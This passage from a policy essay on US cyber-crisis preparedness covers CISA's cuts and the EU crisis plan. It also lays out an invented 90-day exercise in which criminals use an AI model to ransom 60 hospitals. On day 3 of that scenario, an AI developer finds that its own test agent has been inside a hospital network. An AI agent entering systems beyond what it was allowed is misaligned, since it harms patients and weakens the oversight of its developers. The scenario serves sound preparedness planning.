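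CISA has since been trying to rebuild. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, promised hundreds of new staff, and Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, to lead it. In October the agency set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). In November it told staff what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). But the White House's 2027 budget would give CISA about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than in 2025, which would make it harder to keep the people it hires.

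Nobody has measured how much these losses weakened American defences. Legislators asked GAO in August to find out. Some experts doubted that CISA was very effective at protecting infrastructure even before the cuts, which makes the question harder to answer.

Fading attention did some of the damage to CISA, but a president's grievance did much of it. CISA's statute kept the agency in existence and gave Congress a reason to resist the largest cuts, but it did not protect staff or skills. A law can do more if it lists specific services, provides funding for several years at a time and requires the agency to tell Congress before ending any of those services. Loyal users also help. Water utilities and town governments exist in every congressional district, but they can only defend a service if they know they receive it.

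An emergency agency should stay out of subjects that divide the parties, even when it has something useful to contribute. Every essential programme should have at least two people who can run it. Some of the capacity should sit outside the government, as CERT/CC does, so that one dismissal letter or one budget cut cannot remove all of it.

### New or existing, permanent or temporary

In September 2026 Trump called for an AI "czar" and an "AI Force" but gave few details. In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), who run a cybersecurity institute at Auburn University, argue that a new title or organisation achieves little without clear objectives, authority and accountability. They would define the duties first, including placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and reporting serious incidents quickly.

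An existing body is usually better than a new one for emergency work because it already has staff, contracts and a phone number that victims know. Even the Cyber Safety Review Board, which only gave advice, took nine months to set up. The case for a new body is strongest for investigations, which need independence.

End dates suit emergency powers, temporary staff, and experiments. The task force proposed in the *CISA Securing AI Task Force Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, is a useful model because it would report to Congress every six months until the law expired. End dates are dangerous for permanent functions. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, for example, lapsed during a government shutdown that had nothing to do with it. If a law must expire, the date should fall well away from budget deadlines, and an independent report on the law's results should arrive at least six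 months before it expires.

A government can use both an executive order and a statute. An order can assign roles and start exercises this month. A bill should do what an order cannot: give power over companies, shield providers from lawsuits, protect shared records and commit money for years. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told two House subcommittees on 2 December that the country needed Congress "to shore up our institutions" (Leiserson 2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). Any text should be ready before the next large incident creates an opportunity to adopt it, and it should be short enough for legislators to read.

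### How the European Union divides the work

The EU agreed a new crisis plan, the Cyber Blueprint, in June 2025. It divides responsibility by level of decision. National response teams exchange technical findings in one network, and the officials who manage cyber crises in each country coordinate through another, called EU-CyCLONe. If the crisis needs a political decision, ministers take it through the EU Council's general crisis arrangements.

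The European plan is newer than the American one, and its final version is public. But it is only a recommendation, and each member state remains responsible for its own security, so a country that wants to keep an attack quiet can withhold what it knows. The United States does not have this weakness, because its agencies can act for the whole country. However, it has not agreed on the latest version of its plan for dividing responsibilities.

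ENISA runs a large exercise called Cyber Europe to test cooperation. In June 2022, more than 800 specialists from 29 countries spent two days responding to simulated attacks on health care. The scenario began with false laboratory results and an attack on hospital networks, then grew into an EU-wide crisis that included a threat to publish patients' data.

### Ninety days of an invented attack on hospitals

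American exercises have also been useful in exposing faults. Homeland Security ran Cyber Storm, its first national cyber exercise, in February 2006. According to its public report, players handled single attacks reasonably well but treated most incidents as separate events and struggled to see how they were connected. That is still a problem twenty years later. The AI exercise that Einstein helped to run in 2024 contributed to the information-sharing playbook that CISA published in January 2025.

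In the invented rehearsal below, criminals use an AI framework and an open-weight model to break into American hospitals on a Friday evening through a flaw in remote technical support software. By Sunday they have locked the records and pharmacy systems of 60 hospitals in six states. An AI company then finds that one of its own test agents has been inside a hospital network. The two events are unrelated, but the players don't know that.

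| Time | What the players learn | Decision | Who decides | Sign that the plan is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | One hospital's pharmacy system is locked | Disconnect the network and work on paper? | The hospital's duty manager | Nobody on site has the authority |
| Hour 3 | Four hospitals in two states report the same thing | Warn every user of the support program? | CISA's duty officer | The warning waits for proof, or for Monday |
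| Hour 12 | 22 hospitals are affected and ambulances are going elsewhere | Form the coordination group? Ask cloud providers to suspend the attackers' servers? | FBI and CISA, with the health department | The agencies are still arguing about who leads |
| Day 2 | 60 hospitals are affected and response firms are full | Declare a significant incident? Which hospitals get help first? | Secretary of Homeland Security or a named deputy | The hospitals with the best contracts get all the help |
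| Day 3 | A developer reports its agent in one hospital | Is this the same event? Should the developer stop the model everywhere? | CISA, with the Commerce Department's AI centre | Officials blame a runaway AI, or shut down a model that defenders are using |
| Day 10 | Hospitals cannot send bills and are short of cash | Pay them in advance? | Health department | Small hospitals start closing wards |
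| Day 30 | 15 hospitals are still on paper, and the attackers return through unpatched copies | Who still runs the faulty program, and who will help them fix it? | CISA and the program's maker | Nobody has a list |
| Day 90 | The emergency declaration has about a month left | Renew it? Which temporary powers should end? | Secretary, with Congress watching | Officials renew everything and nobody owns the repairs |

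The most valuable decision is whether to warn hospitals at hour 3. A warning sent then could reach up to 56 of the 60 hospitals before the intruders lock them, compared with at most 38 at hour 12, though not every hospital would act on it on a Friday night. The duty officer must therefore be free to send an imperfect warning and correct it later, and the plan should state that nobody will be disciplined for a reasonable false alarm.

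By day 2, the main constraint is the number of responders. If response firms can take only 20 extra victims a month, as in the earlier calculation, 40 hospitals have to wait. A reserve of 120 responders could take on those 40 if it started at once and each hospital needed 60 responder-days of work. At $2,000 per responder per day, this would cost $4.8 million, less than a twentieth of the federal fund. A badly damaged hospital might need several times as much work, but responders would still run out long before money did. Players should have to rank the hospitals by how far patients would travel to the next open emergency room, and the exercise should test whether they keep to that ranking when an angry senator calls.

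The stray agent on day 3 tests whether officials can tolerate uncertainty. The developer's records should show within hours whether its agent touched the other 59 hospitals, but without an agreement to share them, the players will spend the day negotiating for access. Stopping that one agent is easy to justify, unlike stopping the whole model.

The question on day 10 is based on the Change Healthcare attack, after which the federal health insurance agency took about two and a half weeks to open advance payments to hospitals and doctors. A prepared form and a rule on who qualifies could cut that to days.

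The exercise should be uncomfortable for the players. Matthews notes that CISA's 2022 guidance warned of failing communications and lost evidence in the first two days. The organisers should therefore cut off the players' email and telephones at hour 12. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that businesses should ask how they would make phone calls and keep working with "zero service". On day 2 the organisers should remove the secretary and see whether the deputy knows what to do.

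The agencies should also record times, such as the minutes between the fourth report and the national warning. Each fault needs an owner and a date for fixing it. They should run the exercise again within six months, with a different industry, and publish how many faults remain.

### Objections to preparing

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that some disaster plans are "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for events nobody knows how to control, and the plans mainly reassure the public that somebody is in charge. One of Clarke's cases was the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Alaska, in which the industry promised to get equipment to a spill in about five hours. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the equipment barge was not ready and took more than twelve hours to arrive.

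The objection is strong, and rehearsal alone does not answer it, because an exercise can reveal the right problems without leading anyone to fix them. Between January and August 2019, the US health department rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. Its unpublished draft report described confusion over which agency was in charge and no clear source of money. The COVID-19 pandemic began a few months later, before anyone had fixed either problem.

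But Clarke's argument also suggests how to tell a real plan from a fantasy. A real plan makes promises that outsiders can check, such as a warning within an hour of the fourth report, and its owners publish their failed tests. Planners for AI-enabled attacks also have more experience to draw on than the oil industry had with giant spills in Alaska, because the autumn wave provided weeks of evidence about how fast intruders move and how soon the supply of responders runs out.

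A second objection is that, in a panic, legislators may use a bill prepared in advance to grant powers they would refuse in a calm debate. The Patriot Act is the usual example. This risk would remain even if careful planners drafted nothing, because interest groups keep their own drafts ready. Publishing a draft now gives its opponents months to find exemptions broad enough to defeat the rule or powers that have no limit. An expiry date and an independent report would let Congress correct any flaws they miss.

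Opponents can also use the months of open debate to block a good proposal, as happened with oil-spill rules before the *Exxon Valdez*. A proposal that Congress rejects in a calm year may therefore still be a good one. A fair rule is that emergency bills should contain only measures that have already had a public hearing, whether or not they passed.

The last objection is that planners will rehearse the wrong event. After a quarter-century of warnings about a "cyber Pearl Harbor", Americans were slow to recognise an attack that used stolen email. The Crimson Contagion exercise prepared for influenza, and the country got a coronavirus. But the exercise's findings on leadership and money applied to both diseases because they were about the government. The safest preparations are those that would be useful in many kinds of event. A current list of telephone numbers, a signed records agreement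 and a contract with responders would help with a worm, a wave of small break-ins or a stray AI agent.

Plans tied closely to one scenario are riskier, and may do harm if officials see what they have practised instead of what is happening. The easiest protection is to change the scenario for each exercise and have it written by someone who didn't write the plan. A different industry, a failed update that looks like an attack, or an attack that looks like a failed update would each test whether participants respond to the evidence or just repeat what they practised.
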